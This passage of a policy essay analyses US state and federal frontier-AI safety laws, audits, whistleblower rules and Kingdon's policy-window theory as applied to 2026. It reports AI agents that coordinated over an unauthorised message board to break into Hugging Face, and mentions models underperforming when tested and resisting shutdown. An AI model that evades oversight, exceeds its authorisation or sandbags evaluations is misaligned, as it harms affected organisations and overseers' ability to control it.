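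The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover a programmer on another team who sees a manager hide test results, although California's general whistleblower law still applies. It also excludes contractors who test models. Staff must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is "specific and substantial", which is difficult when the concern is about what next year's model might do.

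New York's law has no whistleblower section. The California law that Newsom signed already contains an anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents these provisions in Illinois as going beyond California's approach. Illinois's additions are smaller, such as letting employees take their concerns to the state's emergency management agency.

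Insiders can sometimes influence officials without a legal channel. In September 2026, according to IAPP, people familiar with talks between Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune said the resignation of an Anthropic researcher was a large part of why the senators were working on an AI safety bill. The researcher had warned publicly that the race between AI companies could end in human extinction. This suggests that a named insider can prompt legislators to act more quickly than confidential filings can, but a resignation gives legislators an opinion and few details they could write into law.

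### Tests and audits

According to PolicySoup's *S. 2938 (119th) Bill Overview*, the Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to take part in government testing and, when asked, hand over materials such as code, model weights and training data. Those who refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day. According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the department would offer standardised and classified testing and look for signs of autonomous behaviour and of approaching superintelligence. Congress would receive a detailed recommendation for federal oversight every year.

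Members of Congress who know little about frontier models could support the bill without choosing a licensing scheme, because it would gather seven years of evidence. But the bill provides no new funding, and the department would have to hire specialists whom AI companies pay far more. Classified results would also reach fewer people. A senator could read that a model had failed a test and be unable to explain to colleagues what happened.

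Critics of regulation see the bill as more than neutral fact-finding. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) grants that the department would have no formal power to regulate developers, but argues that compulsory disclosure backed by penalties is already a form of regulation and is "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort." Anyone who presents an evaluation mandate as a modest first step should expect this reply. If legislators hope that the evidence will justify stronger rules, opponents of those rules have a reason to stop them from collecting it.

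Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they can't prove that it lacks one. A tester may ask the wrong question, or someone may find a better way to draw out the ability after the model's release. A model might also perform worse when it can tell it is being tested. Officials could easily mistake a good result for proof that the model is safe.

Illinois requires audits instead of government tests. From January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that no other state has such a requirement. The auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and its payment can't depend on the result. The developer must let the auditor read unredacted documents, but can require this to happen on its premises and limit note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's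 report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure. Cooley (2026) describes this as a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work. But the company writes the framework, so if it sets a high threshold for danger and follows its own procedures, it can pass without the auditor testing the model. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year.

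In Illinois, the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin on the same day, but California already requires the same companies to have a framework. It is less clear who will be qualified to do the audits. California has since passed a law to create a register of AI auditors, but the state has until January 2029 to set it up, a year after the Illinois requirements begin.

### Duties that begin when a model becomes dangerous

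Holden Karnofsky explained if-then commitments in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, then consumers will have no easy way to get that help from it. The "if" is a testable ability, and the "then" is a safeguard that must be ready before the model is widely available.

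People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can agree on a rule that applies only if AI gains a dangerous ability. Someone who expects that ability next year will see the rule as urgent, while a sceptic will expect it never to apply and so to impose almost no burden. A briefer can ask an official who doubts the danger what they would want to happen if a government test showed they were wrong. The official can answer without conceding anything about the present.

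Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies of this kind between 2023 and 2024. Applying them has shown that it is often unclear whether the "if" condition has been met. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold for help with weapons, though it had not established that it had. A company under more commercial pressure could conclude from the same uncertain results that the threshold was still some way off.

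The three state laws partly turn these promises into duties. A large developer's framework must describe its thresholds for dangerous abilities and the safeguards the developer applies when a model reaches them, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer breaks its own framework. Legislators can therefore require safeguards without choosing a threshold for biological or cyber risks themselves.

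But the company still chooses the threshold. It can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The framework can also include exceptions. OpenAI's April 2025 version allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A developer that uses such an exception still complies with its framework. California's highest penalty, $1 million, is also less than 0.2% of the revenue of a company that takes in more than $500 million.

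A stricter version would put the threshold and the safeguard in the law and have someone other than the developer run the test. New York's original RAISE Act went some way towards this by prohibiting large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The duty depended on the model's danger, but the Act did not define that danger precisely enough for a test to settle whether the duty applied. Legislators may find it hard to write a trigger that is precise and does not soon become outdated, as they do with compute thresholds.

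### Expiry dates and updates

A law with a sunset clause expires unless legislators renew it, so political inertia ends the law instead of keeping it in force as it usually would. BillTrack50 reports that the Risk Evaluation Act's testing programme would run for seven years unless Congress renewed it. Members who fear creating a permanent agency could vote for the bill more easily, and everyone would know when they would next have a chance to improve the programme.

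Congress's record with such clauses is mixed. It set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The expiry clause helped win support for the law at first, but little of the law expired. In July 2023, Congress let a federal programme that inspected security at high-risk chemical plants lapse. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate before the deadline.

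An expiry date on a safety law would often favour AI developers, because they would have more money to spend on a renewal vote than the groups that want oversight. An expiry date would suit a rule that burdens many harmless models, because the affected companies would demand a review. It is less suited to a rule whose main benefit is that officials keep learning. Seven years is also a long time in AI, and a programme set up in 2026 would not reach its first renewal until 2033, so the yearly recommendations would matter more than the sunset clause for keeping the law up to date.

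The states require advice on updating their definitions. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after, whether legislators should change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether a company could tell in advance that the law would cover it, and whether an outsider could check. Its recommendations must also match any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes. The department can't change the definitions itself, so an outdated number in them stays in force until legislators pass an amendment.

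New York goes further by letting its new oversight office impose additional reporting or publication requirements without new legislation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Officials can therefore respond to a surprise within months, but companies can't know exactly what the law will require of them, and they will lobby the office as well as the legislature. The law still sets the threshold of 10^26 operations.

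Legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that more legislation may then be needed. But they did not specify any event or test result that would require them to return to the subject.

### How much evidence should come first

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, a group of 20 academics and policy experts, published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in *Science* in July 2025. They argued that evidence should inform AI policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. They wanted governments to monitor harm from models after release, protect outside researchers who test models in good faith, and encourage companies to evaluate models before release and disclose more about their safety practices.

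In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published a few months earlier, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned that calls for evidence can delay regulation that companies dislike. They cited the tobacco industry of the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry of the 1980s, which emphasised uncertainty to make action seem premature. They also argued that a high standard of proof skews attention towards harms that are common and easy to measure, because researchers have little data on harms that nobody has seen yet. In AI, much of the evidence also belongs to the companies that regulation would affect.

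The two groups agree on much of what legislators should do now. Casper and his colleagues list 15 goals for laws that help people find and study risks, including incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent assessments. Bommasani and his colleagues would support most of these. They disagree about what legislators should do while evidence is still limited, which matters most for extinction risk because the clearest proof would come too late.

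The California report takes a position between them. Bommasani helped write it, and three of its leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, were among Bommasani's co-authors. But the experts also drew on the histories of tobacco and fossil fuels, and recommended trusting companies while verifying their claims. They warned that AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm. They also wanted thresholds that governments could adapt, and were wary of using size alone to decide which developers to cover. SB 53 uses revenue to decide which companies have the main duties, but only among those that have passed the compute threshold.

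Casper and his colleagues have the stronger argument about catastrophic risk, because companies hold most of the evidence and can decide what to look for. But their argument doesn't show which binding rule legislators should choose when they know little, and a bad choice could be hard to reverse. Legislators could compromise by deciding in advance what would count as enough evidence. For example, they could require developers to secure their models against theft once two independent evaluators find that a model gives novices real help with a biological weapon. Without such a trigger, legislators can use an evidence-gathering law as a reason to keep gathering evidence instead of acting on it.

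### What officials have learned so far

There is no public case yet of officials using information gathered under one of these laws. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect. California exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from its public records law, so outsiders can't see whether anyone has filed one. From January 2027, the state must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies.

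The secrecy is useful because a detailed report on how a model escaped its controls could help someone repeat the attack, and because companies may be franker in private. But it also prevents legislators from citing most of the evidence in a debate. California's attorney general and emergency office can pass reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but they don't have to.

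With a federal reporting rule, some of the questions that Senator Hawley sent OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in might already have been answered. This is a good argument for such a rule, but a senator with a subcommittee can demand information about one incident without any new law.

The frameworks and transparency reports are public, so officials in any state can read them. But many companies published similar documents before SB 53, so the law mostly stops them from leaving things out or ceasing to publish. The California experts may have influenced officials more than any filing has. SB 53's findings cite their report as one reason for acting, an example of awareness-raising that led to a law after a more specific bill had failed.

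### Whether modest laws help stronger ones

New York's experience gives some support to the fear that a modest law can weaken a stronger one. The original RAISE Act required safety protocols before release and annual reviews, with fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after agreeing changes with the legislature. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as reported in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

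The amendments Hochul signed in March 2026 brought the law into line with SB 53, California's existing law. They cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with SB 53's revenue test. SB 53 gave companies and the governor a ready-made alternative to the stronger text, but Hochul might have weakened or vetoed the bill without it. The final law is still stricter than SB 53 on deadlines, repeat offences and the power to add reporting duties.

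Illinois is the best evidence on the other side. According to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), legislators modelled SB 315 on the California and New York laws and then added audits. The first amendment with the new proposal was filed on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 on 27 May (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The familiar text probably saved legislators weeks of argument over definitions, so they could concentrate on what was new.

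The Illinois votes came before the Hugging Face break-in, so it can't explain them, but it may help explain why Newsom signed two further laws in California in September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models by January 2028, and AB 1405 sets up the register of auditors. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which included outside audits, in 2024, but he approved these outside checks within a year of signing SB 53. IAPP notes that, unlike SB 1047, neither law requires developers to be able to shut down their models.

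Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. DLA Piper (2026) now sees the three state laws as an emerging de facto national standard. A shared standard can make the next addition easier, as it did in Illinois. It can also become the most that any governor will accept, because each departure gives companies another reason to complain about conflicting rules.

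The federal government could settle the matter by adopting the weakest version. Illinois tried to guard against part of this by letting developers follow federal rules in place of its law only if those rules are at least substantially equivalent and include independent audits. California's similar clause covers only incident reports and has no audit condition. A federal law that overrode state laws altogether would override both clauses. In September 2026, OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national requirements while also offering to support state laws.

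## When a proposal can be acted on

New York and Illinois followed California in passing frontier AI laws, but Congress passed none despite having many bills to choose from. A proposal can go unused for years until an event or an election makes officials want it, and the chance to act may then last only a few weeks.

### Kingdon's three streams

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, studied why governments take up some subjects and ignore others. In the late 1970s he carried out 247 interviews with congressional staff, officials, lobbyists and researchers who worked on health or transport. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he concluded that three processes, which he called streams, run largely separately.

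In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something government should deal with, perhaps because of a disaster or a worrying statistic. In the policy stream, specialists draft, criticise and combine proposals, often for years and with no particular event in mind. The political stream consists of the public mood, pressure from organised groups, elections and changes of government. A policy window is a short period when an advocate can join all three streams.

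One of Kingdon's cases is the health maintenance organisation, which provides medical care for a fixed regular fee. Such prepaid care had existed in the United States for decades. In 1970, the Nixon administration was worried about the rising cost of public health programmes and wanted an initiative of its own. Paul Ellwood, a doctor who had been promoting the idea, met officials, and the administration soon adopted it. In 1973, Congress passed a law to encourage these organisations.

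Officials seldom accept an idea the first time they hear it. Kingdon therefore thought advocates had to spend years "softening up" their audience with speeches, reports, hearings and bills they didn't expect to pass. He also found that a disaster rarely puts a subject on the agenda unless it confirms a worry officials already have.

For briefers, then, the choice between awareness and proposals is partly a question of which comes first. An official who has never heard that people could lose control of AI may see an incident as one company's technical fault. Once officials are alarmed, they need text they can use immediately, which someone has to have written beforehand. Introducing a bill with no chance of passing is also one of Kingdon's ways to soften people up. Advocates therefore have to work on the problem and the proposal at the same time, even if officials hear about the problem first.

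Raising awareness requires contacting many offices, because nobody knows which ones will matter when something happens. A proposal needs a sponsor, an estimate of who must comply and, in a divided Congress, some support from the other party. Kingdon found that specialists tend to keep ideas that look workable, fit their values and seem likely to survive budget limits and public opinion.

The theory is hard to prove wrong, since after any failure someone can say that a stream was missing. The second half of 2026 is still a useful test, because many of the proposals have dates, so readers can check which ones existed before the event that made them popular.

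### What members of Congress had noticed by April

In *What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, zroe1 tried to measure how seriously Congress took artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. zroe1 used one language model to search for every member's public statements on AI, and a second to score the members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk and how much they focused on competition with China.

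The first model found no substantial statements on AI from 151 members, about 28% of Congress. Few of the others had treated AGI as a serious prospect, and those few came from across the political spectrum. The parties differed on existential risk only at the extremes. Members of both parties focused on China.

zroe1 calls these results subjective and noisy, and let AI write much of the code. The model may have missed statements, and a member who has said nothing in public may have learned a lot in private. But even a generous reading suggests that most members hadn't publicly addressed the danger that ControlAI and CAIP briefed them about.

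*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, describes a roundtable on 16 April where members of a House Oversight subcommittee discussed AI with executives and academics. Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction." Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said he didn't think AI would kill people but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

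Among the other members, one worried that federal workers were putting sensitive data into chatbots, and another asked about pornographic images that use a real person's likeness. A third feared that a model might refuse to let American forces take lethal action. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, raised AI's energy demand and its use in the war with Iran. Min feared a revolution if Congress didn't prepare for AI's effects on people's lives, and Eric Burlison, a Republican, asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

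These members already thought AI was important, but they raised at least six different problems in one meeting, most of which call for different laws. A licensing rule for frontier models would do nothing about federal workers and chatbots. A briefer in April would have had to explain which danger a proposal addressed before the proposal made sense.

Many also talked about Mythos, a model that Anthropic offered only to selected customers because it could apparently get past ordinary cybersecurity. This was a kind of softening up, because three months before OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, the members had already heard that AI could hack major institutions.

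### Old bills and a new incident

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in late July. By 23 July, House members had proposed one bill to let federal authorities halt AI models and another to require independent security audits, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The second appears to be the FRONTIER Act, by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates to June. Either date suggests that Obernolte and Trahan drafted most of it before OpenAI's disclosure.

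Most of the other federal proposals also had a history.

| Proposal and sponsors | What existed before the disclosure | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | The bill, introduced in September 2025 | The sponsors pressed for a vote in mid-September |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Probably most of the text | Trahan was rewriting it in November |
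| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | The idea, which SB 1047 had included | Introduced in late July, and Lieu plans to pursue it in the next Congress |
| Bill by Thune and Klobuchar | A similar bill that a committee approved in the previous Congress | Still unpublished in mid-September |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | The idea of a kill switch | One senator blocked it on 16 September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Sanders's call for a pause in late 2025 | Announced on 3 September and unveiled in full on 23 September |

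Josh Hawley used the incident to open his inquiry into OpenAI. He and Richard Blumenthal then used it in a letter asking congressional leaders for a vote on the two senators' year-old testing bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes them as saying that the attacks had "removed lingering doubts" about whether AI agents could damage computer systems.

The bill suited the event well. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had sent two researchers to OpenAI for six days with a colleague from another organisation. They found that more than 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. But they couldn't query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity, as Hawley complained in a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).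 A federal testing programme with access to model weights could have queried it.

Hawley's questions may achieve less. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) points out that House members had asked OpenAI to provide its incident logs by 24 August and received only some of them, a week late. The magazine, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, regards the inquiry as a mild concession to public anger. An inquiry can produce evidence that legislators use later, but only if the company answers.

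Senators Klobuchar, Thune and Cruz, spurred on by the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, also built their bill on one from the previous Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). This is close to what Kingdon would expect, with a new alarm prompting action on an old proposal.

At the 2023 hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for reforms in plain English. By 2026 he had his own proposal, a bill that would require a kill switch on any advanced model sold in the United States and leave the companies in control of the switch. On 16 September, he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which lets a bill pass quickly if nobody objects. Fellow Republican Rand Paul objected. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Paul thought Congress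 should understand the technology better first, and that he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into prescription software.

Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence. Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay. Paul's point about scope was reasonable, and a narrower definition might have settled it. But Kennedy had reason to distrust a study. The Senate held its AI forums in 2023, and Congress did little with the resulting report, according to Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

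Bernie Sanders's bill proposes a remedy he had earlier offered mainly for a different problem. When he called for a pause in late 2025, he talked mostly about workers losing their jobs, according to Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*. In September 2026, he justified a pause by the loss of human control, citing the summer's incidents. He announced the bill before releasing its text, according to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026).

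That bill's definition of superintelligence also shows the influence of the summer. A bill written during an alarm can be timely and still define its subject by the latest incident. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the criteria include the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation, which OpenAI's agents had already done, and the ability to keep operating when someone tries to shut the system down. If meeting one criterion were enough, the permanent ban could cover models that nobody would call superintelligent.

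By mid-September, officials recognised the problem and had several proposals, but lacked the political support to pass any of them. Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves, and President Trump called the warnings a "hoax." The House was about to leave for six weeks, until after the midterm elections. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the window before the elections "essentially shut."

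The agreement that did follow needed no vote. On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) says that the accord left open the possibility of regulation but consisted largely of voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. It matched the self-regulation that Johnson had recommended two weeks earlier. Kingdon observed that policy windows also close when officials feel they have dealt with a problem, and a signed accord makes that easier to claim.

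### What the briefers asked for

In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, "I wish I had a nice simple solution I could push, but I don't" (Associated Press' *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions*). By September 2026, he had a request, but it was not detailed. Sanders had invited members of both chambers to a private briefing on 16 September with Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

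Hinton told reporters, "We need to slow down." He thought Congress had about a year, and not much longer, to put safeguards in place, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He gave a deadline and a direction, but a staffer would not know from those remarks what to draft.

HuffPost Greece's *Ο «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) reports that Kennedy was the only Republican senator who came. Sanders, the host, had announced his proposed ban two weeks earlier, so other Republicans may have expected the briefing to promote it, though they may also have had no time or interest. If the proposal did keep them away, it narrowed the audience before the speakers explained the problem. Kennedy's request to the Senate on the same day can't be a result of the briefing, because Everett and Gold had reported his plan that morning.

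When AI company employees sign a general warning, politicians are likely to attach their own remedies to it. Sanders quoted more than 1,000 scientists at leading AI companies, apparently the signatories of the July letter *Pacing the Frontier*, who saw "a real risk" that AI would develop too fast for people to understand or control. The sentence he quoted doesn't propose a law, but he used it to support a pause and a ban. A smaller number of employees later endorsed his bill by name, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said, "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)).

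Dario Amodei of Anthropic made more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, the news agency ANI reported. That step was the easiest to accept because the companies could take it without a new law or each other's agreement, while the other two depended on competitors and foreign governments.

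Amodei and Altman took the wider request to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. They said they were willing to slow down and urged governments to agree on global safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation. Six days after the session, both executives signed Trump's accord, which contained voluntary commitments rather than the global rules they had requested.

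OpenAI had also called for mandatory national requirements on 9 September, the day Hawley sent his questions. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that policy needed "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection," and the company emailed congressional offices urging them to pass "foundational" safety legislation, IAPP reported. An office that agreed would still have had to decide what to require, though OpenAI would presumably have been willing to help.

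This overlap fits poorly with Kingdon's idea of separate streams. OpenAI's models had caused the incident, its staff had published a report explaining it, and its lobbyists were asking Congress for a law. METR's researchers could question the company's account of the problem, but only with the access OpenAI gave them.

### The risk of being late and the risk of being second

Everett and Gold's article appeared less than eight weeks after the first House bills. CAIP took about ten months to publish its first model bill. A group that started drafting on 23 July 2026 and worked at that speed would have finished in May 2027, and even a much faster group would have been late. Anyone who wanted Congress to consider a particular text that September needed to have most of it written beforehand.

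However, having a bill ready didn't produce a federal safety law. Hawley and Blumenthal had a bipartisan bill that suited the incident, but they couldn't get a vote on it before the recess. Disagreement among the parties, the president and the industry mattered more than a lack of drafts. A briefer who had spent the previous year persuading Johnson's allies that the danger was real might have helped more than one who wrote another bill.

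Restrictions on selling chips to China got further after the New York Times reported in late October that American officials believed a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Lawmakers were soon circulating updated versions of existing export control bills to attach to the annual defence bill. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions. By 1 December, the restrictions were not yet law, but they could pass as part of the defence bill.

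Both parties had worried about China for years, as zroe1's survey found, so the scandal confirmed an existing concern. The chip control bills were already written, and lawmakers could attach them to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. AI safety bills were also written, but they lacked both the existing concern and a bill to attach them to. This comparison supports awareness-raising, because advocates of chip controls didn't have to explain the problem from the beginning. It also supports drafting, because lawmakers could update their bills within weeks.

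Advocates who arrive without draft text risk having to negotiate from someone else's terms. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but also override state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. A group with its own draft could have offered a replacement clause, while advocates who had only raised the alarm would have had to accept or oppose these packages.

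Missing a chance to act on a proposal matters less if another will come soon. Hinton, who gives Congress about a year, can't count on that. Someone who expects more time has a stronger reason to fear a weak federal law that overrides state laws, since Congress may not return to the subject. How someone weighs these two dangers therefore depends partly on how soon they expect AI to become uncontrollable, which officials and advocates also dispute.

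In the midterm elections, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so Democrats would need four Republicans to pass one, and 11 to override a veto if every senator voted. According to Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, so some of their concern is probably about electricity bills and local land rather than loss of control of AI.

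Some members have used the time between windows to revise their proposals. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would override only weaker state laws and require audits of systems that help build their successors. Trahan may lose her Republican partner, Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the stronger version. Sanders's bill had little chance of passing, but Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected Democratic senator, built on it in his own plan, which would ban both superintelligence and AI systems that design more capable ones.

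Members are also preparing for the next incident. A cross-party group in the House has formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus of more than two dozen members, who plan to help write bills and assess the causes when an AI system malfunctions. If the caucus succeeds, Congress would have its own draft bills and its own people to explain an incident. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will join the House in January with a plan for federal safety standards.

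Other advocates want a pause to give legislators more time. Irreplaceable, a new group, has begun a campaign costing at least $1 million to halt all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, thinks a halt would let Congress write better laws. But passing a pause would require the political agreement that the more modest bills haven't yet won.

By 4 December, Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas should go into a final bill, or on whether it should override state laws. Congress also hadn't settled who would write the bill. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a House select committee on AI to protect their own authority, and the Senate hadn't decided whether to create its own committee. An advocate with a finished bill in January may not know which committee to take it to.
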